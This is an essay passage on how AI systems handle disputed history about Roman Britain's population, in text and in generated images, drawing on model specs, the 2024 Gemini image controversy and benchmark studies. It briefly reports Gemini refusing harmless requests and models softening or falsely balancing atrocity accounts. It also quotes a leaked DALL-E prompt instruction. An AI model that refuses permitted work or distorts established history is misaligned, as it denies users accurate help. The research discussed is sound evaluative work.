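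The rule on truth-seeking applies in both political directions, so it covers a claim that everyone in Roman Britain was white as much as a claim that African families were typical there. But the order's examples all concern bias in one direction, such as a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, but the memorandum omits that example when it restates the rule.

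The order lists "systemic racism" as an objectionable concept to build into models. This could make it harder for a model to describe the study that proposed structural racism as an explanation for plague deaths in medieval London, because an accurate description has to mention that proposal. Presenting it as the researchers' hypothesis should be both accurate and compliant with the order, but a nervous vendor might train its model to leave it out.

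Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the memorandum doesn't explain how a model is supposed to determine what is accurate, and that it lets vendors evaluate themselves. Agencies may ask vendors how a model handles information that is incomplete or open to interpretation, but they don't have to. Hickok also argues that language models have no mechanism for determining facts and reflect how often a view appears in their training text. This argument is a fair warning about cases like the Beachy Head Woman, who is described as African on many old web pages. But it goes too far for a system with search, which can compare a news report with the abstract of the study behind it.

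In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic describes the behaviour it wants from its Claude models. It asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when official scientific or government bodies take a different position. It treats answers kept vague to avoid controversy as a form of dishonesty, which it calls "epistemic cowardice".

Anthropic also tells Claude not to create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. If a user asks whether Africans were common in Roman Britain, a list of every African known from inscriptions would mislead, even if each entry were correct. A system asked whether any foreigners lived there would be just as misleading if it said only that four in five of the people sampled had no detectable foreign ancestry.

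On political topics, Anthropic wants Claude to prefer neutral terms and to represent several perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus". It also lets Claude answer within a framework that is clear from context. If a student asks who settled in Kent according to Bede, "the Jutes" is an honest answer, although objects in Kentish graves suggest a more complicated history.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a similar document for that company's models, and users or developers can override many of its defaults. It includes a section headed "Assume an objective point of view", as TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reports. OpenAI explains in *Intellectual freedom by design* that objectivity matters especially where political or cultural viewpoints compete, and that the goal there is to help users explore several perspectives rather than offer a single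 answer. This is good advice for a question such as whether the Roman conquest was good for Britain, but poor advice for a question such as how many of the Roman-period people in a study had foreign ancestry, which has one right answer.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 August 2026 that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Questions about past populations often contain such premises, as in "Why were so many Roman officers black?" and "Why does the BBC pretend there were Africans in Roman Britain?" The system should correct the premise in a sentence and then answer whatever remains of the question.

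OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target and doesn't claim that its models already follow it perfectly. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well the models follow it.

For disputed history, the main gap in these rules is guidance on how much uncertainty to express, and about which claims. Evidence about ancient populations is always incomplete, so a duty to acknowledge uncertainty applies to almost every answer, and a model could fulfil it by hedging everything. The order and the memorandum set no limit on hedging. Anthropic does, by condemning deliberate vagueness, but its advice on political topics doesn't explain how to recognise a lack of consensus. A model has to judge consensus separately for each claim. For example, specialists agree that foreigners lived in Roman Britain but disagree about how many.

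### A drafting procedure

Once a system has worked out what the user is asking and how strong the evidence is, it can draft the answer in six steps.

1. *Lead with the best-supported claim that answers the question.* Some users will read only the first sentence, and "This is a complex and sensitive topic" tells them nothing. The claim also has to be relevant. It is certain that people moved around the Roman empire, but that doesn't tell a user whether any black people reached Britain.
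2. *Attach confidence to each claim.* An answer can say that foreigners "certainly" lived in Roman Britain and were "probably" a minority. The system should use each of these words for the same strength of evidence, whichever political side the claim seems to favour.
3. *Give every number its unit and its sample.* "Roman Britain was 20 per cent foreign" has neither. "About one in five of the 200 or so Roman-period people sampled had detectable ancestry from outside Britain" has both.
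4. *Name the real point of disagreement.* In this case, specialists question whether the people sampled represent the whole province.
5. *Say what would change the answer.* DNA from more rural cemeteries could raise or lower the figure. Mentioning this helps the user see that the uncertainty comes from missing evidence.
6. *Mention the political dispute only if the user asks about it or it explains the question.* A pupil doing homework on Roman York doesn't need to hear about a quarrel on Twitter, but someone who asks why people were angry about a cartoon does.

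A short answer won't need a sentence for every step, and a claim that nobody disputes needs only the first.

An answer has to state its confidence in each claim separately, because one hedge can't fit claims of different strengths. Suppose an answer makes three independent claims, with probabilities of 99, 90 and 50 per cent. The chance that all three are true is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.50, or about 45 per cent, so "Some of this may be wrong" fairly describes the whole answer. But a reader who applies that hedge to each claim will doubt the 99 per cent claim as much as the 50 per cent one. If the answer opens with "Historians are confident that" instead, the reader will trust the weakest claim far too much.

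Deciding what context to include is harder. TechRadar calls OpenAI naive or disingenuous for implying that important context can be separated from controversy. For example, if a system says that black people very probably lived in Roman Britain and adds that most inhabitants were of local descent, one user may think the addition plays down the first point, while another may think it would be misleading to leave it out.

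An AI system can decide whether to add context by considering whether the user would otherwise draw a false conclusion. Someone who hears only "very probably" could picture a crowd like one in London today, so a few words about numbers are worth including. An answer that says only that most people were local also needs context, because the user could conclude that nobody came from abroad.

### Equal space and "historians disagree"

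If an answer gives each side a paragraph, readers may think the two sides have equal support. For example, if a user asks whether anyone in Roman Britain came from abroad, a paragraph of evidence followed by a paragraph of doubts would wrongly suggest that specialists disagree.

Journalists have the same problem. The Online News Association's *Balance and fairness* asks whether a reporter who quotes an official who doesn't believe in global warming must also report the scientific consensus. The reporter should, because readers can't judge the official's view without knowing how well the evidence supports it.

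A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls OpenAI's approach to presenting both sides well-intentioned but crude, and would rather have AI systems distinguish carefully between facts and values. That distinction helps with the cartoon. Whether a North African officer could have served in Roman Britain is a factual question, and the answer should follow the evidence. How far children's television should try to reflect its present audience is a question of values, on which a system can reasonably give several views similar space.

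The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes a different standard, called "maximum equal approval". On a controversial topic, the same percentage of people on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible.

Suppose 80 per cent of one side and 50 per cent of the other approve of an accurate answer about Roman Britain. To meet the standard, the system would have to find an answer that both sides approved of at the same rate, even if that meant blurring a well-supported finding. The side that was harder to please would gain the most.

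The standard makes more sense for questions of values. It also helps check whether an answer describes people's arguments fairly, since a critic of the cartoon should be able to recognise his own objection in the answer. But approval can't show whether a factual claim is true.

The phrase "historians disagree" misleads in a different way. It is nearly always true, because historians disagree about some part of every large subject. But a user who asks whether there were Africans in Roman Britain will think historians disagree about that. "Historians agree that people from North Africa lived there, but nobody knows how many" is still short and much more informative.

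The phrase "historians disagree" is also misleading when the evidence is missing. Nobody knows how many people of sub-Saharan descent lived in the province, but historians aren't split between estimates of 200 and 20,000. In such cases the system should say that the evidence is missing, so that the user doesn't look for rival schools of thought that don't exist.

### "Were there black people in Roman Britain?"

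An answer that overclaims might read: "Yes. Black people were a common sight in Roman Britain, and one of them, Quintus Lollius Urbicus, governed it. DNA has confirmed that Africans settled throughout the province."

"Common sight" makes a claim about how many people there were, but the evidence shows only that some were present. "One of them" implies that Urbicus had an appearance that nobody knows he had. "Confirmed" is wrong because the clear DNA evidence of West African ancestry in early England comes from the seventh century, not the Roman period.

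A dismissive answer might be: "Some activists say so, but this is a modern political idea. The Romans had no concept of race, so the question doesn't really make sense."

A user who reads "Some activists say so" learns who likes the claim but nothing about the evidence. The sentence about race gives a difference between Roman categories and ours as a reason not to answer.

A sound answer would be: "People we would call black today very probably lived in Roman Britain. Inscriptions show that people from Roman North Africa lived there, and the army stationed a unit of Moors on Hadrian's Wall. Some of these people were probably black, though the records rarely describe anyone's appearance. Nobody knows how many there were. A large, settled population of sub-Saharan descent is very unlikely, because it would probably have left a clearer trace in British DNA. DNA from more Roman-period skeletons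 could make the answer more certain."

An answer can say "very probably" even when no individual case is certain, because many small chances can add up. Suppose 300 people came from Roman Africa over almost four centuries, and each had a separate 1 per cent chance of being someone we would call black. The chance that at least one was black is 1 minus 0.99 to the power 300, or 95 per cent. If each person's chance were only 0.1 per cent, the result would be 26 per cent, but with 3,000 arrivals it would again be 95 per cent. These figures are invented, and the real ones are uncertain enough that a plain "yes" would be too strong.

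### "Was Roman Britain ethnically diverse?"

An answer that overstates the case for less diversity might be: "No. DNA has proved that Roman Britain was ethnically homogeneous. The only foreigners were soldiers and officials, who went home."

The genetic studies found people of foreign descent, so they can't have proved that the population was homogeneous. "The only foreigners" is also wrong, because isotope analysis has identified women and children among the migrants. "Yes, it was as multicultural as modern London" would be equally bad, because it also makes a claim about the whole population that nobody has evidence for.

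A dismissive answer might be: "Yes, very. You may read that most people there were native Britons, but that is a nationalist talking point." Nationalists may well like to quote the finding that most people were native Britons, but it is among the best-supported claims about the province's population.

A sound answer would be: "Roman Britain's towns and forts were fairly diverse, and the countryside was much less so. People came from across the Roman empire and beyond, including women and children. Most inhabitants, even in the towns, descended from people who lived in Britain before the conquest. In a 2026 genetic study not yet peer-reviewed, about one in five of roughly 200 Roman-period people had detectable ancestry from outside Britain. Specialists question whether that sample represents the whole province, because it includes more people from towns than from the countryside. The first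 two centuries are especially uncertain, because most families then cremated their dead, which destroys DNA."

"Fairly diverse" is a judgement, so the answer immediately gives the findings behind it, and a user who thinks one in five is a small share can describe the population differently. The answer includes the word "detectable" because the method could have missed migrants from nearby regions such as Gaul.

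The answer also uses "ethnically" to refer to where people and their ancestors came from, which is almost certainly what the user means. It makes no claim about which group anyone felt they belonged to.

### "Was the BBC cartoon accurate?"

The question involves several claims and makes little sense without the political dispute, so the system should mention both. A sound answer would be: "If you mean the schools cartoon with a dark-skinned Roman commander, it shows something possible. A man from what is now Algeria governed Britain around AD 140, though nobody knows what colour his skin was. But the BBC called the cartoon's family 'typical', and the evidence doesn't support that. Most people in the province were of local descent, and nobody knows how many families resembled this one. In the 2017 Twitter argument about the cartoon, its critics had a fair point about the word 'typical', though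 there was good evidence for its defenders' view that Roman Britain was diverse."

The answer "Yes. Cambridge University confirmed that the cartoon was accurate" would overclaim. Cambridge's classicists didn't assess the cartoon, so "confirmed" misrepresents their support for a different claim as support for the cartoon's accuracy.

It would be dismissive to answer, "The cartoon was diversity propaganda, so its history isn't worth discussing." That answer gives no evidence for its claim about the makers' motives, and the officer could be historically possible whatever they intended. "Only far-right trolls objected to it" would also be dismissive, because it leaves out the objection to the word "typical".

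The last sentence of the sound answer gives both sides some credit only because each was right about something different. It doesn't endorse Watson's accusation about the BBC's motives or Taleb's argument from modern DNA. If one side had been wrong about everything, the system shouldn't have looked for something to praise.

### When the user pushes back

A user who dislikes an answer may respond with evidence, with an argument or only with annoyance. Bayes' rule shows why the system should treat these differently:

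odds after the reply = odds before × (chance of this reply if the claim is true ÷ chance of this reply if it is false)

Someone with strong political views would probably call an unwelcome answer biased whether or not it was true, so the fraction is close to 1 and the complaint should not change the system's confidence. A well-conducted DNA study is much more likely to find African ancestry in a skeleton if the person had it, so the fraction can be far from 1 and the system should change its answer.

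Suppose a user replies to the answer about black people in Roman Britain: "That's woke nonsense. If Africans had lived there, we'd see their genes today." The system can ignore the insult and respond to the argument: "Modern DNA is evidence against a large African population that stayed and had many descendants, but it can't rule out a smaller one. At least two people with recent West African ancestry lived in seventh-century England but left no obvious trace in people living there now. I'd still say 'very probably', because inscriptions show that people from North Africa lived in the province."

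Another user might reply: "You're erasing black history. What about the Beachy Head Woman?" The system could say: "Many books and websites call her African, but that identification was based on the shape of her skull. A DNA study published in December 2025 found that her ancestry was local. I still think black people very probably lived in Roman Britain, because the case for it doesn't depend on her. But there is no good evidence that they were common."

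Both replies keep the words "very probably" and address the user's point without apologising or commenting on the user's politics. Anthropic suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing a response that would suit them all. People who ask about black people in Roman Britain include pupils, teachers, nationalists and anti-racism campaigners. Their follow-up questions will differ, but the system should give them all the same account of the evidence.

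The same approach works for the cartoon. If a user asks, "So you admit the BBC lied?", the system could answer: "The word 'typical' went further than the evidence. Lying would mean the BBC knew this, and I have no evidence that it did." If a user asks, "So the critics were just racists?", it could answer, "Some of them were abusive, but the objection to 'typical' was reasonable whatever their motives." If a user wants a yes or no on whether Roman Britain was diverse, it could answer, "Yes for the towns and forts, mostly no for the countryside."

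Sometimes the user will be right. If someone points to a newly published genome from a Roman cemetery in Britain with clear sub-Saharan ancestry, a system with search should look up the study and check the finding. If the result holds up, the system should change its answer from "very probably" to "yes". A system without search can say that such a result would settle the question but that it can't check the study.

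Some users want an argument instead of an answer. For example, a pupil who has to defend the cartoon in a class debate might ask for a speech. Anthropic doesn't consider a persuasive essay dishonest, because both Claude and the user know that it doesn't state Claude's own views. The speech can lead with Urbicus and leave the other team to raise the word "typical". But it shouldn't call Urbicus black or claim that Cambridge approved the cartoon, because the pupil would probably take those claims as fact.

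## Making a picture when the population is uncertain

A pupil preparing for that debate might also ask for a picture of a street in Roman York. The system could write that people from many places lived there and that nobody knows how many looked different from their neighbours. A picture can't leave that open, because everyone who faces the viewer needs a skin colour, a hair colour and a nose, and a guessed face looks just as definite as one based on a genome. A picture of one person is harder still, because viewers may take the only Roman soldier they see as typical. The BBC's cartoon family had the same problem.

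An image generator is a program that turns a written request, or prompt, into a picture, using patterns it has learned from captioned images. Those patterns include stereotypes. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which image generators tended to draw doctors as men and nurses as women. To counter this, companies and researchers use *diversity instructions*, text that a user or the system adds to a prompt to ask for people of varied race or gender.

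### Gemini in February 2024

Google added an image generator to its Gemini chat app at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, it had drawn Vikings and Second World War German soldiers of various races, as well as female popes, according to *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025). Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that Google stopped Gemini from drawing people on Thursday 22 February and that the pictures had spread widely that week. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

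Raghavan wrote that Gemini has users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see a range of people. Google had tuned the feature to show that range, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", including people in particular historical settings. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

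Raghavan didn't explain how the tuning worked. According to *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention* (Shaw, Ye and colleagues, 2025), reports at the time described a system that rewrote users' prompts. In such a system, when a user types "a Viking", a language model with a standing instruction to vary race and gender might change this to "a South Asian woman dressed as a Viking". The image generator receives only the new version, so it can't distinguish what the user asked for from what the language model added.

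Shaw and colleagues imitated this with a leaked instruction, said to come from OpenAI's DALL-E, to specify a descent and a gender for each person in "ALL images with people". They report that it produced results similar to Gemini's for a variety of historical prompts, but they checked this only informally and don't know whether Google used the same method. Because the instruction makes no exception for historical images, it would produce this kind of mistake even if the language model had accurate information about what Vikings looked like.

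Google immediately switched off pictures of people, and Raghavan promised extensive testing before they returned. Michigan Public (2024) quotes a note to staff in which Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, promised new product guidelines, a better launch process, and more evaluation and "red-teaming" (deliberately trying to make a system fail). Neither man gave a rule for when a historical picture should show a range of people.

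Such a rule is easy to apply at the extremes. A medieval pope should be a man, and people walking dogs in a modern city should vary. A street in Roman York is harder. It should show some variety, but nobody knows how much, and the variety would differ from that of a British street today. Shaw and colleagues doubt that there is always a clear line between requests that call for diversity and those that don't. They point out that audiences loved the musical *Hamilton*, in which actors of colour play America's Founding Fathers. But people at a theatre know they are watching actors, while a pupil looking at a generated street scene may take it as a reconstruction.

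### What diversity instructions cost in accuracy

Wan and colleagues built a test called DoFaiR to measure the problem. It has 756 items, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Each item consists of a historical event, a group of people who took part, and a record of which races or genders were present and which was the most common. The researchers asked two image generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2, for pictures of each group, then repeated the requests with a diversity instruction added, such as "from diverse racial groups". A program called FairFace detected the faces in each picture and classified each face as one of seven races.

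One measure is whether the picture's most common race is the right one. Another, *involved-group accuracy*, covers all seven races:

accuracy = (races correctly present + races correctly absent) ÷ 7

If everyone in a real group was white and the picture shows white and black people, one race is correctly present and five are correctly absent, so the score is 6 ÷ 7, or 86 per cent. A third measure compares the number of races in the picture with the number in the record. These are DALL-E 3's results on race:

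| Request | Most common race (accuracy) | Races involved (accuracy) | Extra races per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "From diverse racial groups" | 72.3% | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with retrieved facts | 78.2% | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| "Irrespective of their skin color or races" | 72.2% | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The same, with retrieved facts | 81.1% | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Both instructions lowered involved-group accuracy by about eight points. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, from 63.7 per cent to 60.8 with one instruction and 58.6 with the other. About 35 per cent of the race items became more diverse and less accurate, but another 20 per cent became more diverse without losing accuracy.

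Comparing rows of the table is safer than relying on any single score. On average, 2.3 of the seven races are present in each race item, so a picture with no faces would be right about the other 4.7 and score 68 per cent, which is higher than DALL-E 3 scored with no instruction. The face classifier also makes errors that add races that aren't in the picture. If it labelled 95 per cent of white faces correctly, it would find at least one non-white face in 40 per cent of pictures of ten white people. Such errors affect every row, so they matter less when rows are compared.

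The paper's headline figure, a 182 per cent rise in divergence from the real level of diversity, is also less useful than the table. It averages a 57 per cent rise for race with a 307 per cent rise for gender. One of the DALL-E 3 results used to calculate the gender figure is identical to a Stable Diffusion result on all four of the paper's measures, which suggests a copying error.

To recover the lost accuracy, Wan and colleagues gave a language model Wikipedia passages about the event and used it to add the relevant facts to the prompt. This made involved-group accuracy higher than it had been without a diversity instruction. Telling the language model only to think step by step worked less well. It sometimes correctly identified everyone involved as a man, then generated a plan to change this to satisfy the diversity instruction.

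The recovery is encouraging, but the researchers found the Wikipedia passages with the same search method they had used to write the answer key. So the result shows that an image generator can follow supplied facts, but not that those facts would be right for a population that historians dispute.

Friedrich and colleagues also found that context helps when they tested nine image generators on 60 prompts, some with a fixed race or gender and some without. Most of the generators, including Google's later model Imagen 3, rarely added people of the wrong race or gender. They more often showed too little variety where the prompt left room for it. Adobe's Firefly showed the most variety but also made inappropriate additions most often. The best results came from having a language model decide what each prompt implied before rewriting it.

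However, their list of prompts with a fixed race includes "roman legionary", "medieval european peasant" and "viking". Rome recruited legionaries in Syria and North Africa as well as Europe. The four racial labels in the test were African, East Asian, Indian and Western, so a generator that drew a Syrian legionary could lose marks for a historically sound picture.

### HistVis and the guessed population of the past

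*Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) describes HistVis, a set of 30,000 AI-generated images. The prompts combined 100 everyday activities with ten periods from the seventeenth century to the twenty-first, as in "A person cooking dinner in the 17th century". Three image generators (FLUX.1 Schnell and two versions of Stable Diffusion) each drew every combination ten times. The researchers used FairFace to label the faces, then compared the results with percentages that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, had estimated for each activity and period.

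By this measure, the generators drew too many white people. The white share was 58 percentage points above GPT-4o's estimate in FLUX.1's farming scenes and 68 points above it in its art scenes. FLUX.1 also drew too many men, even in cooking scenes where GPT-4o's estimate was mostly women.

The size of the gap depends on what GPT-4o was estimating. The researchers told it to consider the whole world, not focus on a region such as Europe. That is reasonable for a prompt that names no place, but it means white people in a seventeenth-century Dutch kitchen would count as overrepresented. The results can't show whether a picture of seventeenth-century Dutch people, let alone Romans in Britain, has the right demographic mix.

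De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić compared GPT-4o's estimates with historical statistics where they could. The error averaged 4.6 percentage points but was 17 points for Europe's share in the nineteenth century. The comparison covered only three of the 20 categories of activity, began in the nineteenth century, and used continents instead of races. The researchers acknowledge these limits and call the estimates a coarse approximation, not a substitute for historical records or experts.

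### Who wrote the answer key?

DoFaiR and HistVis both took their reference answers from GPT-4o. Those answers may be good enough to catch a generator that shows the Founding Fathers as a racially mixed group. But when the reference answer is disputed, the test measures only whether the generator's image matches a language model's answer. For example, a language model in 2024 could easily have listed the Beachy Head Woman as African.

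DoFaiR also leaves out the hard cases by design. All its events date from 1700 or later. GPT-4o chose the events and used Wikipedia to label the people in them, and Wan and colleagues then removed items for which GPT-4o found no evidence. Two student volunteers checked 100 of the race items and judged about 92 per cent of the labels correct. Removing uncertain items makes the test cleaner, but it excludes the kind of uncertainty found in most questions about Roman Britain.

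Even with a perfect answer key, DoFaiR could not adequately assess a picture of a Roman street, because its labels record which races were present and which was the most common, but not how common the others were. If the record for a Roman town listed white, Middle Eastern and black people, with white people the most common, a picture with 18 white people and one from each of the other groups would score the same as one with eight white people and six from each of the others. HistVis compares percentages, but they are GPT-4o's guesses. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić repeated part of the comparison with a second language model and got similar results, but this is only weak evidence that the percentages are right, since the two models probably learned from much of the same text.

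FairFace's seven racial labels (White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino) are a further problem. Nobody in Roman Britain was Latino, but FairFace could give that label to a plausible Italian or Berber face. A skull program has a similar limitation, because it can only match a skull to the modern groups in its database. *BiasIG* (2026), another test of image generators, avoids classifiers like FairFace because they often confuse a picture's main subject with the people in the background.

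Published scholarship is a better standard for checking AI output. According to The Debrief, *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past* (Magnani and Clindaniel, 2025) compared hundreds of AI-generated pictures and texts about Neanderthals with 2,063 scholarly abstracts from 1923 to 2023. DALL-E 3's pictures were closest to the scholarship of the late 1980s and early 1990s, and ChatGPT's texts were closest to that of the early 1960s. If the same is true of Roman Britain, pictures could reflect the old view of its migrants as soldiers and officials long after specialists have dropped it.

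Specialists could also write the reference figures themselves. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a way to measure pictures against any reference group that the tester supplies. Its historical example is a group of programmers who were all women. A generator that drew equal numbers of men and women for that group would be balanced by gender but historically wrong. For a Roman town, archaeologists could supply a range instead of a single figure, and a set of pictures would fail only if it fell outside the range.

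Researchers don't seem to have tested the image generators of 2026 on past populations. DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 are old, so their scores are a poor guide to current products. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares newer models with the US census. It reports that Google's Imagen-4 Fast greatly overrepresented white people compared with the other models, and underrepresented black people for every prompt where their real share was above 5 per cent. That is the opposite of Gemini's fault in 2024, though a test on present-day Americans can't show how the model would depict Romans. *AnachroBench* (2026) tests whether models can detect modern objects in photographs from 1870 to 1929. A model that does this well might detect a wristwatch on a centurion without having any information about who served in the army.

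### Twenty people in a Roman-British street

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a busy street in a town in Roman Britain around AD 200, and the picture has room for 20 adults. In the 2026 preprint's sample, which over-represents towns, one person in five had outside ancestry, so showing four of the 20 adults with outside ancestry would be a fair starting point.

Four is only an average. If the 20 people were a random sample from a town where one person in five had outside ancestry, there would be a 22 per cent chance that exactly four had it and an 84 per cent chance that between two and six did.

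Inferring appearance from ancestry is harder. Some of the four might have come from Gaul or the Rhineland and looked much like the Britons around them. Others might have had one foreign grandparent and no visible sign of it. No study shows what share of people with outside ancestry would have looked noticeably different, and predictions of skin colour from ancient DNA are too uncertain to provide an estimate.

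Invented figures show how much this matters. If a quarter of the people with outside ancestry looked noticeably different, a street of 20 people would have one such person on average, and 36 per cent of streets would have none. If half did, the average would be two, and 12 per cent of streets would have none. So a picture in which nobody looks foreign is reasonable, and so is one in which two people do.

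A picture of a street in which half of the 20 people look African or Asian would be misleading. Even if everyone with outside ancestry looked different, ten or more of the 20 would do so in only about 0.3 per cent of streets. But a system that drew a hundred streets with nobody who looked foreign would also mislead its users. If a quarter of the people with outside ancestry looked different, about 64 of those streets should include at least one person who does.

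Drawing the other 16 people as pale blonds would be as much of a guess as any other choice. Even the Beachy Head Woman's skin was most probably in the "intermediate" category, based on her DNA. In a farm scene, all 20 people could reasonably look local.

An image generator may not follow such precise instructions. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) describes requests for just three adults in a medical setting, with the sex, race and age of each specified. With the better of two methods, the generator HiDream got the whole combination right 22 per cent of the time. Stronger generators may do better, but a system shouldn't assume that a request for four people in 20 has worked.

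An AI system can have a second model inspect the picture. In tests for *BiasIG*, a specially trained model correctly identified the race of the main subject in 98.6 per cent of pictures. If it were that accurate on each face in a crowd of 20, it would get them all right about 75 per cent of the time. This is enough to catch a street where half the people look East Asian. No inspection could tell a Gaul's face from a Briton's, but the picture doesn't need to show that difference.

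### Deciding what to draw

The simplest policy is to draw the most common case. If a user wants one ordinary inhabitant of Roman Britain, the system draws someone who looks local, which is the best single guess. But if 30 pupils each request a townsperson, all 30 get someone who looks local, although about six of the townspeople should have some outside ancestry. The context-aware method in Friedrich and colleagues' study could have this effect, because it queries a language model several times about what a kind of person looks like and keeps the majority answer. A minority that appears in a fifth of the answers would then be missing from every picture.

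Spreading the variety across several pictures avoids this. In *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), a language model proposes a percentage for each group, with sources and a level of confidence, and the system then draws a set of pictures in those proportions. This suits a user who wants a dozen characters for a board game, but it works much less well for someone who wants one picture, because they will see either a local or a foreigner and can't tell which is more common. A person would also have to check the percentages, since they come from a language model. For Roman Britain, the main danger is that "20 per cent with outside ancestry" becomes "20 per cent black".

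A caption can express the uncertainty that the picture can't. The system could write beneath the street scene: "An imagined street around AD 200. Most townspeople were of local descent, and a minority had ancestors from elsewhere. Nobody knows how many looked different from their neighbours, so these faces are guesses." People often copy a picture without its caption, so the system could also put a shorter version inside the image. Recent generators seem able to do this. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) asked GPT-Image-2, Grok Imagen 2.0 and Seedream 5.0 Flash to judge a claim inside a picture, with "uncertain" as one of the options, and the lettering was generally legible. The text should be optional, though, because someone making a poster wouldn't want it across the sky.

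The system can also ask the user a question before drawing. Shaw and colleagues tested an elaborate version of this with 29 people, who made collages using four interfaces. One interface offered competing interpretations of the prompt, each with a reason based on Wikipedia, and drew nothing until the user had chosen one. People using it said a picture had expanded their original idea 21 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for an interface that added diversity without telling the user. Participants tended to reject these unannounced additions as inauthentic.

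This is good evidence that people dislike having their requests changed without explanation, but the study measured reflection rather than accuracy. The interface favoured Wikipedia pages with signs of controversy and was instructed to challenge what an average person would imagine, so for Roman Britain it might offer the most disputed account ahead of the best-supported one.

As with the teacher's class play, it helps to ask the user about the setting, such as whether the street is in a fort town or a small market town. "How diverse would you like it?" is a sensible question for a novel or a play but a poor one for a history lesson, because the user's taste has no bearing on who lived there.

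For the 20-person street, it is usually best to make one picture and explain in a short caption that the faces are guesses. The system should send the generator a description based on the evidence, without any general diversity instruction: "A busy street in a Roman-British town around AD 200. Twenty adults, most with the varied colouring of people native to Britain, and one or two who look as if their families came from the Mediterranean." "One or two" is a judgement within the reasonable range.

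If a user specifies what the people should look like, the system should normally draw that. A black soldier on Hadrian's Wall and a street where everyone looks local are both possible, and neither picture needs a lecture. But if the user wants to label either one "typical of Roman Britain" for a lesson, the system should explain in a sentence what is known about how common such people or streets were.

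## What published tests show about language models and disputed history

Nobody seems to have published a test of what language models write about the make-up of past populations. The nearest tests cover the atrocities and propaganda of the past century or so, general knowledge of past societies, everyday facts, and weather reports in old German documents. They give some evidence about faults that would matter in answers about Roman Britain, such as leaving out the awkward part of an account or stating a guess as confidently as a fact.

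### HistoricalMisinfo

HistoricalMisinfo is a set of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, wrote two short accounts of each event, a factual one based on mainstream scholarship and a "revisionist" one that a government or ideological movement has promoted. "Revisionist" here means distorted, which is much narrower than the usual sense that includes the ordinary revision historians practise. For example, in the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, a waste tank exploded in the Urals and spread radiation over nearby villages. Soviet officials said nothing or called it a small industrial accident.

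The team asked about every event in 11 ways, including a plain question, a textbook passage, a fact check, a museum label, a social media post and a set of debate arguments. A language model wrote the 5,500 requests, and five mid-sized models answered them. Three models then judged by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account. The team repeated the test with requests that explicitly asked for the revisionist version, such as a post defending a country against "false accusations".

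| Model | Non-factual answers, neutral request | Non-factual answers, revisionist version requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31.6% | 96.9% |

When asked neutrally, models rarely endorsed the distorted account outright. They did so in 0.8 to 4.2 per cent of their non-factual answers, depending on the model, so even for Mistral this was only about 1.3 per cent of all answers. The most common fault was softening or omission, such as describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". The second most common was false balance, which means treating the factual and distorted accounts as equally valid. It made up 45 per cent of Grok-3-mini's non-factual answers, or nearly 5 per cent of all its answers. This is the best available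 evidence that models sometimes treat a well-established account as merely one side of an argument, a mistake similar to dismissal.

The form of the request mattered too. Models did worst on social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and best on fact checks, structured data records and textbook passages. Someone who asks for a two-line caption about Roman York may therefore get a less reliable account than someone who asks the same model to check a claim.

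However, "non-factual" covers more than distortion. In one test, the model was asked to write a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. The request didn't name Kyshtym, and the model invented a dam burst that killed hundreds of people. This is a bad error, but no government ever promoted the story, and the vague request helped to cause it.

The exact percentages are also uncertain. One judge put GPT-4.1-mini's non-factual rate at 8 per cent and another at 28 per cent, though all three judges ranked Grok-3-mini best and Mistral worst. When five people rated a sample of 30 answers, the judges' majority verdict matched the human majority 86 per cent of the time. If the judges are wrong about one answer in seven, their errors could account for a large part of a rate of 11 per cent.

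The figures above 80 per cent mostly measure whether models follow instructions. Ortu and colleagues count compliance as a failure, which is reasonable when someone requests a museum label denying an atrocity, but less so when a pupil openly asks for one side of a class debate. These results can't show what a model would write if a user asked it a neutral question and then pushed back.

### Why this scoring doesn't suit open disputes

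HistoricalMisinfo depends on having, for each event, one account that the researchers regard as true and one that they regard as distorted. Researchers could not supply a true account for some questions, for example how many people in Roman Britain had African ancestry, because nobody knows the answer.

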